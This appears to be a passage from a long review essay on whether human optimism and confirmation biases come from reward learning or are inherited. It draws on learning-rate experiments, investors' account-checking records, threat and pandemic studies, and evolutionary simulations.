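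### Other tasks, other species and doubtful feedback

In their 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and Lebreton report the same general asymmetry across tasks and species, and take this as evidence that people revise beliefs and values in similar ways. Other researchers have found unequal learning rates in monkeys and rodents, which presumably have no flattering self-image to protect. If the animals' bias has the same cause as the human one, that cause is probably simpler than self-image. Researchers have since looked for the pattern in language models too. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) compared how useful this bias and a simple tendency to repeat choices would be to evolving learners.

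Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear what an outcome is evidence of. In a 2025 experiment, participants received feedback that might reflect their skill or might be random. They tended to attribute success to their ability and failure to chance, and they gave more weight to positive feedback than to negative. This suggests another possible source of unequal learning, because someone who decides that a loss was bad luck has no reason to lower her opinion of her skill, and so will seem to have a low learning rate for losses. However, the participants didn't have a generally inflated view of themselves. They were more confident when the feedback was random, which suggests that they were overconfident when blaming outside causes.

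Feedback can also come from someone who may be wrong or lying. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, found that the reliability of feedback affects how biased people are when they learn from reward. One reviewer, in comments published with the paper, questioned the assumption that biased learning is irrational. As with the life-event task, a person can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still look biased to an observer who has different starting beliefs.

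### Habit can look like unequal learning

The most serious objection is that people might just repeat their choices out of habit. Suppose a man habitually orders the same lunch most days. He learns equally from good and bad lunches, but often orders the same thing even after a bad one. A researcher who assumes that only past results affect his choices will mistake this habit for a low learning rate for bad outcomes.

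Kentaro Katahira raised this problem in 2018. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested it with a model that includes both unequal learning and habit. Each option has a habit strength, which rises whenever the person chooses it and fades when he doesn't, whatever the outcome. His preference then depends on value and habit together:

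preference for A over B = β × (value of A − value of B) + φ × (habit strength of A − habit strength of B)

Here β is how much he responds to value, and φ is how strongly he tends to repeat his earlier choices. Sugawara and Katahira ran Palminteri's task online with 143 people. They found the usual biases when their model left out habit, but the biases disappeared once they included it, both when people saw one outcome and when they saw two. Palminteri and colleagues had checked for repetition in 2017, but they tested only the effect of the most recent choice, which misses a habit that builds up over many trials. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed the 2017 data, the bias vanished in the version that showed one outcome and shrank in the one that showed both.

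Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues, in which 16 people had learned more from outcomes that were worse than expected. That asymmetry remained after the change of model, so habit didn't explain it. This shows that learning rates can really be unequal, but the pessimistic direction counts against the review's claim that the same bias appears across tasks. The experiment included risky options and some forced choices, either of which might explain the difference.

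Palminteri's reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), pooled nine experiments by supporters and critics, with 363 participants and about 126,000 choices. Allowing for gradual habit made the confirmation bias significantly smaller, but it remained significant in most of the experiments and in the pooled data. On this analysis, people tend to repeat their choices and also learn more from outcomes that support them.

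That gives little reassurance, because the combined model can't reliably tell habit from bias with the usual amount of data. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran showed this in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* by simulating participants with realistic habits who learned equally from everything, then fitting the combined model to their choices. The fitted model showed a confirmation bias in nearly every case, although none existed. This was partly because the standard fitting method starts from the assumption that habits are weak, and so counts some repetition as biased learning. Even without that assumption, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, while real participants usually make a few hundred.

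Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. For each of ten published experiments, they worked out how much false bias the participants' habits alone would produce, then checked whether the observed bias was larger. They measured bias both as the difference between the two learning rates and as that difference divided by their sum.

| Experiment | Participants | Choices each | Outcomes shown | Plain difference passes | Relative difference passes |
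|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues, win or nothing | 50 | 96 | Chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, win or lose | 35 | 96 | Chosen | Yes | No |
| Palminteri and colleagues, one outcome | 20 | 192 | Chosen | No | No |
| Palminteri and colleagues, two outcomes | 20 | 192 | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Chambon and colleagues, experiment 1 | 24 | 720 | Chosen | No | Yes |
| Chambon and colleagues, experiment 2 | 24 | 640 | Both | Yes | No |
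| Chambon and colleagues, experiment 3 | 30 | 360 | Chosen | No | No |
| Chambon and colleagues, experiment 4 | 20 | 600 | Chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Sugawara and Katahira, one outcome | 143 | 192 | Chosen | No | No |
| Sugawara and Katahira, two outcomes | 143 | 192 | Both | No | No |

Only three experiments pass on both measures, and the two largest fail on both. But when all ten are pooled, the bias is clearly larger on either measure than habit alone would produce, with an average gap between the learning rates of about 0.1. This pooled result is the best available evidence that the bias is real, though it is smaller than the original studies suggested. A single experiment of the usual size can easily miss the bias or show one that doesn't exist.

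Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, studied people pressing buttons for reward and found that more of them tended to alternate than to repeat. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found in simulations that the false bias can still appear in a group that alternates on average, because the few strong repeaters distort the result more than the alternators offset it.

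They also designed a task in which habit and bias should lead to different choices. People first learn about two good options and two bad ones. In each pair, one option pays steadily and the other varies a lot. They then choose between the two good options, and between the two bad ones, without seeing any more outcomes. People with a confirmation bias should overrate the variable good option, because they usually chose it and gave its best payouts extra weight. They should underrate the variable bad option, because they usually rejected it and gave its worst payouts extra weight. Habit alone should produce no preference within either pair, and a taste for risk should favor the variable option in both. They tested this design only on simulated participants.

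Zhou, Guo and Yu raise a different objection in *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, using a Bayesian model. In the model, people assume that payouts may change over time, and they gradually lower their estimate of any option they haven't chosen lately. A woman with two equally good lunch places would drift into always using one of them, because she would value the other less the longer she stayed away. The model fitted people's choices better than unequal learning rates did, and it produces the same strong preference between equal options. It is harder to see how it would explain the reversed bias when people see both outcomes on every trial, since they then have fresh evidence about the option they rejected.

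### Reward as the thing people learn about

Participants in these experiments use their wins and losses to estimate how much a symbol pays. They are not rewarded for thinking highly of the symbol. If they overestimate it, that is because they weigh wins and losses unevenly. Nothing in the model suggests that they find the overestimate pleasant or keep believing it for that reason.

In the optimal expectations model, optimism comes from the pleasure of anticipation, but the two-rate rule has no term for pleasure. A learner who expects to win 75% of the time when the true chance is 50% may even feel worse than one with accurate expectations, because each loss falls 0.75 short of her expectation and each win exceeds it by only 0.25.

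It is therefore doubtful that the two-rate rule produces motivated belief. The learner's wants determine which outcomes count as wins, but she needn't want the symbol to be a good one. The confirmation results come closer to motivated belief, since people may well want to have chosen correctly. To test that, an experimenter could vary how much participants care about being right while keeping every payout the same, for example by telling half of them that the task measures intelligence. If the gap between learning rates were larger in participants who cared more, the wish to be right would be influencing what they learned.

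It is also unclear whether the participants hold false beliefs. The researchers inferred values from choices, and Lefebvre and colleagues couldn't tell whether people in the 2017 experiments were learning how likely a symbol was to pay or only how good it was. Someone can keep choosing a favourite symbol without thinking that it pays three times in four. Researchers could test whether participants also overestimate the odds by asking them for the odds and paying them for accuracy, as Coutts and Barron did.

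## Looking away as a rewarded action

In the choice tasks, each result appeared on the screen whether or not the participant wanted to see it. Outside the laboratory, people often decide whether to look. The man with the unopened bills learned nothing from bad news because he avoided reading it. If reward taught him to avoid it, he could be wrong about his finances even if he learned equally well from whatever good and bad news he did read.

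### Seeing a lion and turning to look

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argues that learning from reward suits behaviour but not perception. Someone who travels to lion country and gets mauled should plan fewer such trips, and learning from reward produces that change. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from pleasure and pain in the same way would learn not to recognise lions, and the person would be eaten. Alexander concludes that reward trains the parts of the brain that handle behaviour, and that the parts that handle perception must learn in some other way.

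Turning one's head falls between the two. Suppose a large yellowish blob appears at the edge of a man's vision. Turning towards it is a movement, so reward can train it, but its purpose is to find out what the blob is. Alexander thinks most people would turn. People are worse at checking on their taxes. Someone who suspects he has fallen behind dreads opening his budgeting program, so he leaves it closed and falls further behind.

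Alexander guesses that taxes and politics are such new problems that the brain handles them with a mixture of circuits, only some of which reward can train. If reward could train all of them, a man could convince himself that he had paid his taxes, and even a letter from the tax office wouldn't change his mind. If reward could train only 5% of them, he could still learn not to check whether he had paid. Alexander calls this speculative and cites no measurements of which circuits people use for their taxes.

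In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answers some readers who rejected the starting point. One points out that a learner trying to maximise its total reward would still see lions, because a mauling is much worse than a ruined day. Alexander replies with an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow pleases him and a red one upsets him. Misreading them would cause him no later loss, yet he doesn't start to see red arrows as green.

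This is a good argument that something protects perception from being distorted by pleasure, but the protection needn't be a separate kind of learning. Alexander concedes that a visual system altered enough to flip the arrow might also make harmful mistakes elsewhere. The protection also seems weaker when the evidence is unclear. The investor can look at his arrow for as long as he likes, but Engelmann and colleagues' participants saw each striped patch for only 150 milliseconds, and they were slightly worse at recognising the one that could bring a shock.

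### How reward affects what the world model learns

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has proposed a more detailed mechanism. The brain's world model learns by predicting what the senses will detect next and correcting its errors. Byrnes points out that people don't spend all day opening their wallets hoping to find them full of cash. One look at an empty wallet corrects the world model, however much the owner wanted the money.

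Reward learning instead selects actions and thoughts, dropping those with low valence and trying others. It selects actions including where to look, what to read and whom to talk to, so it determines what evidence the world model receives.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. She can't just decide to believe it, but she can follow news sites that cover every brawl at a left-wing march and spend her evenings with friends who tell similar stories. Her world model then learns correctly from the evidence it gets, but that evidence is a biased sample.

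She can also avoid an opposing argument before she knows what it is. She has learned that taking a good argument seriously sometimes leaves her in doubt. Doubt is unpleasant, perhaps because her friends would respect her less or because she would have to rethink a lot. She can foresee this, so the idea of reading the article already has low valence, and she closes the page. She may sincerely wish she were more open-minded, but she will read the article only if that wish outweighs the discomfort she expects.

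The same selection happens when people think without new evidence. Byrnes assumes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose a man is working out how to open a coconut. The image of the open coconut adds 3 and the effort of considering each method subtracts 1, so each thought comes to +2 and he keeps going. Now suppose an engineer is trying to think of ways her new design could fail. The image of failure subtracts 3 and the effort subtracts 1, so each thought comes to −4 and she will stop at the first excuse. This is one reason organisations give the job to a red team, a separate group who want to find the flaw.

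Byrnes also describes how valence can affect beliefs without any looking away. He thinks the brain treats valence as a kind of sense data and uses it to sort things into categories. A person who likes a company may therefore guess that it hasn't broken competition law. This can be a reasonable guess, since good qualities often go together, and she may have nothing to gain from believing it. In a survey, though, her answer would be hard to distinguish from motivated belief.

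Byrnes supports the mechanism mainly with everyday examples. Psychologists have good evidence that people learn from prediction and reward, but it is still a conjecture that reward selects thoughts the way it selects movements. The evidence about looking is more direct. In *A neural network for information seeking*, White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019) studied neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help select actions) of primates. The neurons' activity predicted when information about an uncertain reward would arrive, and spontaneous rises in that activity came just before the animals shifted their gaze. This suggests that the brain selects where to look partly by the information it expects to get, but not that it avoids bad news.

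### What it costs to open a bill

Standard decision theory has no place for the man's behaviour. *Uncertainty and Denial* gives the usual definition:

value of information = expected value of the best decision with it − expected value of the best decision without it

If the value of information is defined only by its effects on decisions, it can't be negative, because a person who learns something useless can still do what he would have done anyway. But this definition leaves out feelings, such as the pain that reading a bill can cause.

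Suppose the man thinks there is a 70% chance that the bill will cause him distress of 10 and a 30% chance that it will bring relief of 2. Then:

value of opening it now = 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 2 = −6.4

If he leaves it unopened, he feels nothing today but later loses 20 on average through late fees and bad planning. If opening it prevents that loss, he is 13.6 better off opening it.

To learn this from experience, his brain has to connect the later loss with leaving the bill in the drawer. Let c be the fraction of the loss that credit assignment attributes to his avoidance. The learned value of leaving the bill is −20c, so he will leave it whenever c is below 6.4/20, or 0.32.

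A longer delay probably lowers c. The table assumes that c halves with each week between the avoidance and the loss.

| Loss arrives after | c | Learned value of leaving the bill | What he learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.91 | −18.1 | Open it |
| 1 week | 0.50 | −10.0 | Open it |
| 2 weeks | 0.25 | −5.0 | Leave it |
| 4 weeks | 0.06 | −1.3 | Leave it |

The loss is the same in every row, but he learns to avoid it only if it arrives within about 12 days. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the research described here measured c.

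One difficulty for Byrnes's account is that people don't have to learn everything by trial and error. If the man can foresee his distress at reading the bill, he should also be able to foresee the late fee. A defender could answer that thinking about the fee is unpleasant too, so the man drops that thought before it can affect his decision. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any failure to think ahead would fit it.

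### Umbrellas and politics

Byrnes uses the same reasoning to explain why hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a woman has left hers at home. If she checks her bag and finds the umbrella missing, the annoyance has a value of −1, so checking has an average value of −0.2. If she doesn't check, she has a 20% chance of a soaking with a value of −5, for an average of −1. She will learn to check as long as c is above 0.2, which is likely because the soaking comes within hours. She also has another chance to learn every time it rains.

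Political beliefs rarely have such consequences for the person who holds them. Suppose reading an article that makes a strong case against her party's housing policy would cause the same woman 3 units of displeasure. The policy may do great harm, but her opinion has almost no influence on whether it goes ahead, so her own expected loss from being wrong might be 0.01. She would therefore avoid the article even if c were 1.

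The man would open his bills if his brain linked the late fees to the drawer, but the woman personally loses almost nothing by avoiding the article. Reading it might even leave her worse off. One of Alexander's readers observes that researching a political question often leads first to hours of dull reading, and then to friends yelling at you.

Byrnes suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help a little by making people lose money when they are wrong about politics. The dot-counting experiment by Engelmann and colleagues gives this limited support, because higher pay seemed to help by making people look harder. If so, betting should help little when people have no further evidence to look at.

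### Investors who don't log in

Investors provide the best records of looking away, because their brokers log every visit to an account. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) used data on 1,168,309 American retirement accounts from 2007 and 2008. It focused on 100,000 whose owners received no quarterly statements by post and so had to go online to see their balance. These owners logged in 9.5% less often the day after the stock market fell than after other days.

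Most of these visits had little to do with trading. Over the two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one. People who held only bonds logged in more when shares were falling, which suggests that investors were responding to the likely news about their own money rather than the general mood. The tendency to look away also seemed fairly stable, since investors who showed it in 2007 tended to show it again in 2008.

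Investors logged in less often after small losses, but logins rose again after very large ones, starting at a daily drop of about 3%. During the crash of late 2008, many investors checked their accounts although they must have expected bad news. Sicherman and colleagues also cite a smaller study with mixed results, in which investors looked more often after both rises and falls.

Avoiding the account may even have helped some people. Those who looked away also traded less when the market was down, which Sicherman and colleagues suggest could protect them from panic selling. Unlike the man, who lost 20, such an investor would later lose little or even gain from not looking.

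These investors could guess from the headlines that their accounts had lost value, but they didn't know by how much. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also avoid bad news they have already heard. They used records from about 97,000 accounts at a British broker to study logins in the days after an investor bought a stock. If the stock had risen the day before, the investor was 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in, an increase of about 8%. Among investors who had logged in on a Saturday, those whose new stock had gained on Friday were more likely to log in again on Sunday, even though the market was closed and there was nothing new to learn.

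Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues then emailed investors the recent performance of one of their own stocks and offered to pay them for answering questions about it. Investors were 20.8% more likely to accept if the stock had gained than if it had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment mattered less than whether the stock had gained or lost. In a third, promising further information about the stock made little difference.

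This is good evidence that people give up money to avoid thinking about something unpleasant, as Byrnes's account predicts, but weaker evidence about belief. An investor who has just read that his stock is down 12% can avoid the subject without being wrong about it. His belief might become distorted later if he keeps returning to his successes and forgets his failures, as Conlon's memory experiment suggests. Avoidance can also affect other decisions. Investors with a loss on a new stock also traded their other stocks less, and fewer logins accounted for nearly all of the difference.

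*The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel's study of how often people checked their bank accounts, is the closest match to the man with the bills. People checked more often when they had more cash or when their balance moved from negative to positive, and less often when they had more consumer debt. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues add that, according to this research, people could have avoided substantial penalty charges by checking more often. Some of the pattern may arise because people who have just received money check their accounts to pay bills and plan purchases.

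### Paying to stay ignorant

In ordinary life, people may skip bad news because they are busy or can't do anything about it. Charpentier and colleagues (2018) removed most of these reasons with a simulated stock market. Participants invested in two of five companies, saw whether the overall market was rising or falling, and then bid up to 99p either to see the value of their holdings or to keep it hidden. They couldn't change their investments, so the information had no practical use.

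Participants were more likely to pay for knowledge when the market was rising and for ignorance when it was falling. In brain scans, reward regions responded to the chance of learning about a good outcome as if it were valuable, but did not respond this way to the chance of learning about a bad one. The strength of this pattern predicted people's choices. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the chance of learning something, whether the news was likely to be good or bad.

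The second response matters because most people in this task aren't trying to hide the result. *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, the L-DOPA study, repeated the task with 116 people on placebo. Over 200 rounds, they paid on average to see the result in about 71, paid to hide it in about 28, and offered nothing in about 94. Their bids for information were less than 2p higher when the market was up than when it was down.

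Curiosity works against avoidance. In a lottery experiment reported in *Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021), people were more curious about gains than about losses, but greater uncertainty made them more curious about both. The two effects didn't interact, which suggests that separate drives produce them. According to *When knowledge hurts*, people will even accept physical pain for information they can't use. If satisfying his curiosity were worth 2 to the man with the bill, the net penalty for opening it would fall from 6.4 to 4.4, and he would learn to open it whenever c was above 0.22.

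These results support the claim that the brain values looking partly by how pleasant the news is likely to be. They don't show that past relief taught people to look away. The simulated market wasn't a learning task, and the account records begin after investors had formed their habits. An experimenter could test for learning by repeatedly letting people skip their results and charging them for skipping, either immediately or weeks later. If relief trains avoidance, people should skip more results as the experiment goes on, especially when the charge comes late.

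### People who can't stop looking

Anxious people seem to do the opposite of what Byrnes's mechanism predicts. He himself gives the example of a parent whose child hasn't come home by curfew, and who stands at the window imagining an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. These thoughts have very low valence, so on his account her brain should drop them.

Byrnes accepts that this is an exception and attributes it to involuntary attention. A person with a badly itching arm can drop one thought about the itch, but the next will be about the itch too. He thinks anxiety works the same way, and now compares it to the reflex that makes people turn towards a sudden noise.

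A reader comment that Alexander published offers a related explanation for the lion. The reader, who was unsure of the details, suggested that a brain region that helps direct visual attention receives its own dopamine signal, which responds to anything scary or exciting. Noticing a lion would therefore be rewarding for that region, while the decision to open an email would depend on other regions that respond to how well life is going.

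Another reader's simpler answer is that looking brings relief, because "there might be a lion" feels worse than "there is a lion". In the example of the bill, if the man's dread of not knowing is greater than 6.4, he will open the letter at once, even if c is zero. This would also explain why one person avoids looking at a bank balance while another checks it ten times a day. It doesn't explain the parent at the window, who can't find out anything by imagining more disasters.

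Because the account includes both relief and involuntary attention, it can explain looking and not looking equally well. To be useful, it has to predict which will happen, for example from a separate measure of how much a person dreads uncertainty.

### Other ways to divide the brain

The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning comes from a conflict between two planners. One looks for whatever will feel good soon, and the other considers the longer term, including reputation and what other people have said is right. In his example, he is playing the computer game *Civilization* at ten in the evening and knows he should go to bed. The short-term planner tries one thought after another until one overcomes the long-term planner's objection, such as the idea that this turn is a bad place to stop.

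This covers a kind of self-deception that looking away doesn't. The player can see the clock and isn't avoiding any information. He needs an excuse and searches until he finds one. Wentworth gives a similar explanation of why people who have done something wrong often invent a justification, even when an apology would clearly serve them better.

A critic replied that people also overestimate their chances in lotteries and competitions, where doing so seems to bring no short-term gain. Wentworth's account can cover these cases if hope itself feels good, as Brunnermeier and Parker assume. Byrnes doesn't think a second planner is necessary, because a single process that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn to avoid unpleasant ones. He suspects that any AI system able to direct its own thinking would have the same weakness. Both accounts fit the evening at the computer, and neither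 researcher has tested them against each other.

Gabriel, a reader of Alexander's who has trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, proposes another division of the brain, in which the learning parts build a map of everything that matters, good or bad, and the acting parts use it to move towards better outcomes. This would explain why people remember terrible events so well. On this view, thoughts compete for attention according to how likely they are to be right, multiplied by how much the person would gain if they were. When feedback is rare, the potential gain outweighs the likelihood, and people reason towards what they want.

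Gabriel expects people to learn to spot a symbol that signals a shock as reliably as one that signals a sweet drink. The experiment with striped patches gives some reason to doubt this, although its participants couldn't prevent the shock. Gabriel's map might work better when seeing the danger lets a person escape it.

A reader called Fox argues that a proper reward learner would seek accurate beliefs because it chooses the best action for its situation. If there is a lion, running is better than staying, so knowing about the lion helps the learner choose. Fox blames unopened tax letters on the reward signal. People dislike the letters so much that opening one hurts more than they expect to gain from it, and they probably also underestimate how likely a letter is to be bad and how much a bad one would cost them. In the bill example, the distress of 10 would be the mistake, and a calmer man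 would open the letter even if his brain were poor at credit assignment.

Alexander replies with a personal experience. He was on a diet and visiting friends who sometimes left brownies on their kitchen counter. He didn't want to see any, because he would eat them, but he also didn't want to miss them. So he glanced at the edge of the counter and avoided the part where the brownies were most likely to be. This is only an anecdote, but someone who used information as Fox describes would seem to have little reason to look there.

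## Whether the bias is learned or inherited

The investors who stopped logging in and the players who ignored losing symbols already had those habits when researchers began watching them, so their behaviour shows that a bias exists but not whether they learned or inherited it. To find out, researchers need to watch the bias appear, weaken or return.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If a person has learned the bias from reward, its strength should depend on her experience. She should be more biased if her hopeful guesses have mostly turned out well than if they have hurt her, and the bias should fade once it is no longer rewarded. An inherited bias should appear early in childhood, before she has had much chance to learn it, and should persist despite experience that counts against it.

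A trait can respond to circumstances and still be inherited. Skin, for example, darkens in summer and fades in winter without any learning. People might similarly inherit a rule that makes them hopeful in safe surroundings and attentive to warnings in dangerous ones. The table compares what to expect if the bias is learned with what to expect if it is inherited.

| | Fixed inherited bias | Inherited rule that responds to danger | Habit learned from reward |
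|---|---|---|---|
| Young children | Biased | Biased when they feel safe | Little bias until experience builds it |
| Optimism starts to do harm | No change | Bias weakens as soon as the person senses danger | Bias weakens gradually, as losses mount up |
| The danger passes | No change | Bias returns quickly | Bias returns gradually, as optimism pays again |

The speed of the change is therefore a useful but imperfect clue, because a person could also learn over many years to be hopeful in some settings and careful in others, and would then switch quickly between them.

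### Expecting to give a speech

Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, made people anxious before the life-event task, in which participants re-estimate their risks after hearing the statistics. They told 19 volunteers that at the end of the session they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic, on camera, in front of a panel of judges, though the speech never took place. These volunteers saw the room set aside for the speech and had 30 seconds to attempt six hard maths problems. Another 16 volunteers got easy problems and expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge.

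The calmer group made more use of good news than of bad, as usual. The threatened group used both equally, because their use of bad news increased while their use of good news didn't change. The volunteers whose anxiety and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose most also made the most use of bad news. Garrett and colleagues found a similar link with anxiety in 28 firefighters in Colorado, who did the task at the station between calls.

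These volunteers can hardly have unlearned a habit, because the threat was only minutes old, nothing bad had happened yet, and a speech has no bearing on burglary or card fraud. The bias isn't fixed either, since it vanished. The result fits a bias that arousal switches off, which is roughly what Garrett and colleagues propose to explain why such a harmful bias evolved. But adults have had decades to learn to heed warnings when they are on edge, so this experiment can't show whether the switching is inherited.

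The study also used an odd measure of updating, which was each person's correlation between the size of the error and the size of the update. This correlation measures how consistently people responded rather than how far they moved, so someone who always moved a tenth of the way towards the statistic would get a perfect score.

Globig and colleagues reported a similar result from a different task in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021). Participants judged whether they were seeing more phones or more televisions, and one answer was unwelcome. Those who expected a stressful social event needed less evidence than others to reach the unwelcome answer, but just as much to reach the welcome one.

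An alarm that evolved to protect people should work best when the danger concerns what they are looking at. But in both experiments, the threat had nothing to do with the question. When Engelmann and colleagues threatened people with a shock that depended on the pattern they were judging, people leaned towards the answer that meant no shock. I find this contrast awkward for the idea of an evolved alarm, though a defender of the idea could reply that those participants couldn't avoid the shock.

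### The bias during the pandemic

A pandemic lasts long enough for people to learn from it, unlike the threat of a speech, which is over within an hour. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) compares 123 people in France who did the life-event task at different times: 30 in October 2019, 34 during the first lockdown in spring 2020, 31 in May 2021, and 28 in June 2022, when the state of emergency had ended. The 58 people tested outside the pandemic changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. The 65 tested during it showed no such bias. By June 2022 the bias had returned to about its earlier level.

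Twenty-eight people from the 2019 group repeated the task during the first lockdown. In 2019 they had moved their estimates by 14.4 points after good news and 6.2 after bad. In lockdown they moved them by 2.3 points after good news and 9.3 after bad, although this apparent reversal wasn't statistically significant.

This looks like what the learned account predicts, since expecting to stay healthy had suddenly become a dangerous habit. The timing fits less well, because the bias had already gone in the first weeks of lockdown and another year of the pandemic didn't reduce it further. The task also included misfortunes such as tooth decay, which people had learned nothing about from the virus. An inherited rule that responds to danger explains the sudden loss of the bias and its later return at least as well as learning does.

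But such a rule should work the same way each time, and here it didn't. In the speech experiment, threatened people gave more weight to bad news, while in France the clearest change was that people gave less weight to good news.

The comparison is also flawed because everyone tested outside the pandemic came to a laboratory, while everyone tested during it took part online. Careless participants might move their estimates away from the statistic, but the researchers found that people online were no more likely to do this than people in the laboratory. This makes the flaw less worrying but doesn't remove it.

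One kind of optimism persisted during the pandemic. As at other times, people thought misfortunes were about 3 points more likely to happen to someone else than to themselves. If the results are right, people's response to news changed within weeks, but the optimism they had already built up did not.

Beron, Solovey and colleagues (2024), in *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating*, tested 388 people in Buenos Aires, starting 17 days into Argentina's quarantine. The test used 24 facts about the virus, such as the share of cases that required intensive care. People updated their beliefs equally after good and bad news. But the study had no pre-pandemic group, and people might never have shown a bias about facts like these, which concern the whole population. People with an anxious temperament did favour good news, and how anxious people felt at the time made no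 difference. This is puzzling, because the most anxious people should have been the most balanced if anxiety turns the bias off, as the speech experiment suggests.

Depression may also be associated with a loss of the bias. In *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, 13 of 14 healthy people updated more after good news than after bad, compared with 9 of 15 people with depression. This is weak evidence about whether the bias is learned or inherited, because depression runs in families and also follows painful experiences. In the simulations in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, more optimistic agents updated more after good news, and pessimistic agents updated more after bad. A person's general outlook, whatever its source, might therefore be enough to produce the asymmetry, and the difference between healthy and depressed people may not lie in their learning rates.

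### Children and adolescents

Moutsiana and colleagues (2013), in *Human development of the ability to learn from bad news*, gave the life-event task to people aged 9 to 26. Participants of all ages used good news about equally well, but younger participants used bad news less accurately, so the bias was strongest in the youngest.

The bias was strongest in the youngest participants, which counts against the simplest learned account, in which it builds up over years of reward. A general difficulty with percentages can't explain the result, because it would have affected how participants responded to good news too. The bias looks more like something people start with and partly grow out of.

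But a child could learn the bias in nine years. Adults praise small children for confidence and protect them from most of the consequences of being wrong, so optimism may be rewarded more consistently in those years than at any later age. Teenagers then start to face the consequences of their own mistakes, which could explain the change. The change could also come from the brain maturing on an inherited schedule, with little influence from experience. The study can't separate these explanations, because it tested each person at only one age. A better test would compare children of the same age who differ widely in how much their mistakes have hurt them.

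### Tests with the answers at the bottom of the page

None of these studies controlled what participants had been rewarded for. Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011) came closer in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*. They gave people a test, with the answers printed at the bottom of the page for some. Those with the answers scored higher, evidently because they looked at them. Everyone then predicted their score on another test without printed answers. The people who had cheated expected to keep doing well, even when a wrong prediction would cost them money. Being recognized for their first score made them overestimate their next one even more.

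We would expect the effect of recognition if the bias is learned, because recognition made the flattering belief more rewarding. But an inherited tendency to protect a good reputation would produce the same behavior. Some of the overestimate may not be motivated, because a person who glances at an answer and thinks "I knew that" may be making an ordinary mistake about her own memory.

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), Chance, Gino and colleagues gave people several more tests without answers. Participants' predictions stayed too high after one disappointing score and became realistic only after repeated feedback. After another test with the answers, participants overrated themselves again.

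The slow correction looks like learning, since an inherited response to error would have appeared at the first bad score. The quick revival shows that participants had corrected only their belief about their score on this kind of test, and were still ready to take credit for scores they owed to the answer key. That readiness may be inherited, or it may be a habit too old for a few tests to change.

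Two of the co-authors on both papers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted in 2021 because of fabricated data. That was a different study, but the retraction is a good reason to want an independent replication of both papers.

### Letting the bias evolve in simulations

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can simulate whether selection would favour unequal learning rates. Hoxha and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated learners five inherited numbers, including separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. Each learner made 160 choices between options that paid with different probabilities. The 50 who chose the better option least often left no offspring, the best 50 left two each, and the rest left one. The researchers ran the simulation for 200 generations and repeated it 100 times in each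 setting.

| Setting | Runs in which a positivity bias evolved |
|---|---|
| Options pay 25% and 75% of the time | 100% |
| Options pay 45% and 55% | 100% |
| Options pay 5% and 55% | 100% |
| Options pay 45% and 95% | 36% |
| The two options swap odds once | 84–100% |
| They swap 7 times | 52–96% |
| They swap 31 times | 0% |

The ranges depend on how regular the swaps were. In most settings the bias helps by exaggerating the gap between the options, as it did in simulations by Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz. When both options pay well, losses are rarer and more informative, so it is better to learn from them. When the odds swap every five choices, a loss is often the first sign of a swap.

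The bias does harm when every option is well rewarded, so if people adjust their learning rates to their surroundings, it should shrink or reverse there. Chambon and colleagues found the bias whether the symbols gave good or poor rewards, which suggests that people had it before they came to the laboratory. They could have inherited it, or learned it over a lifetime in which most of what they tried didn't work. The test is also weak, because in the simulation the rich setting favoured pessimism only slightly, with an average gap of 0.03 between the two learning rates.

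Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, let the same two learning rates evolve in agents that chose between a safer option and a riskier one. A high learning rate for bad outcomes makes a learner avoid risk. Suppose the safe option is worth 10 and the risky one gives 0 or 30 with equal chances, averaging 15. An agent that values both correctly tries the risky option and gets 0. If its learning rate for bad outcomes is 0.5, its estimate of that option falls to 7.5, so it goes back to the safe option and may never discover that the risky one is better on average. If the rate is 0.1, the estimate falls only to 13.5, and the agent tries the risky option again.

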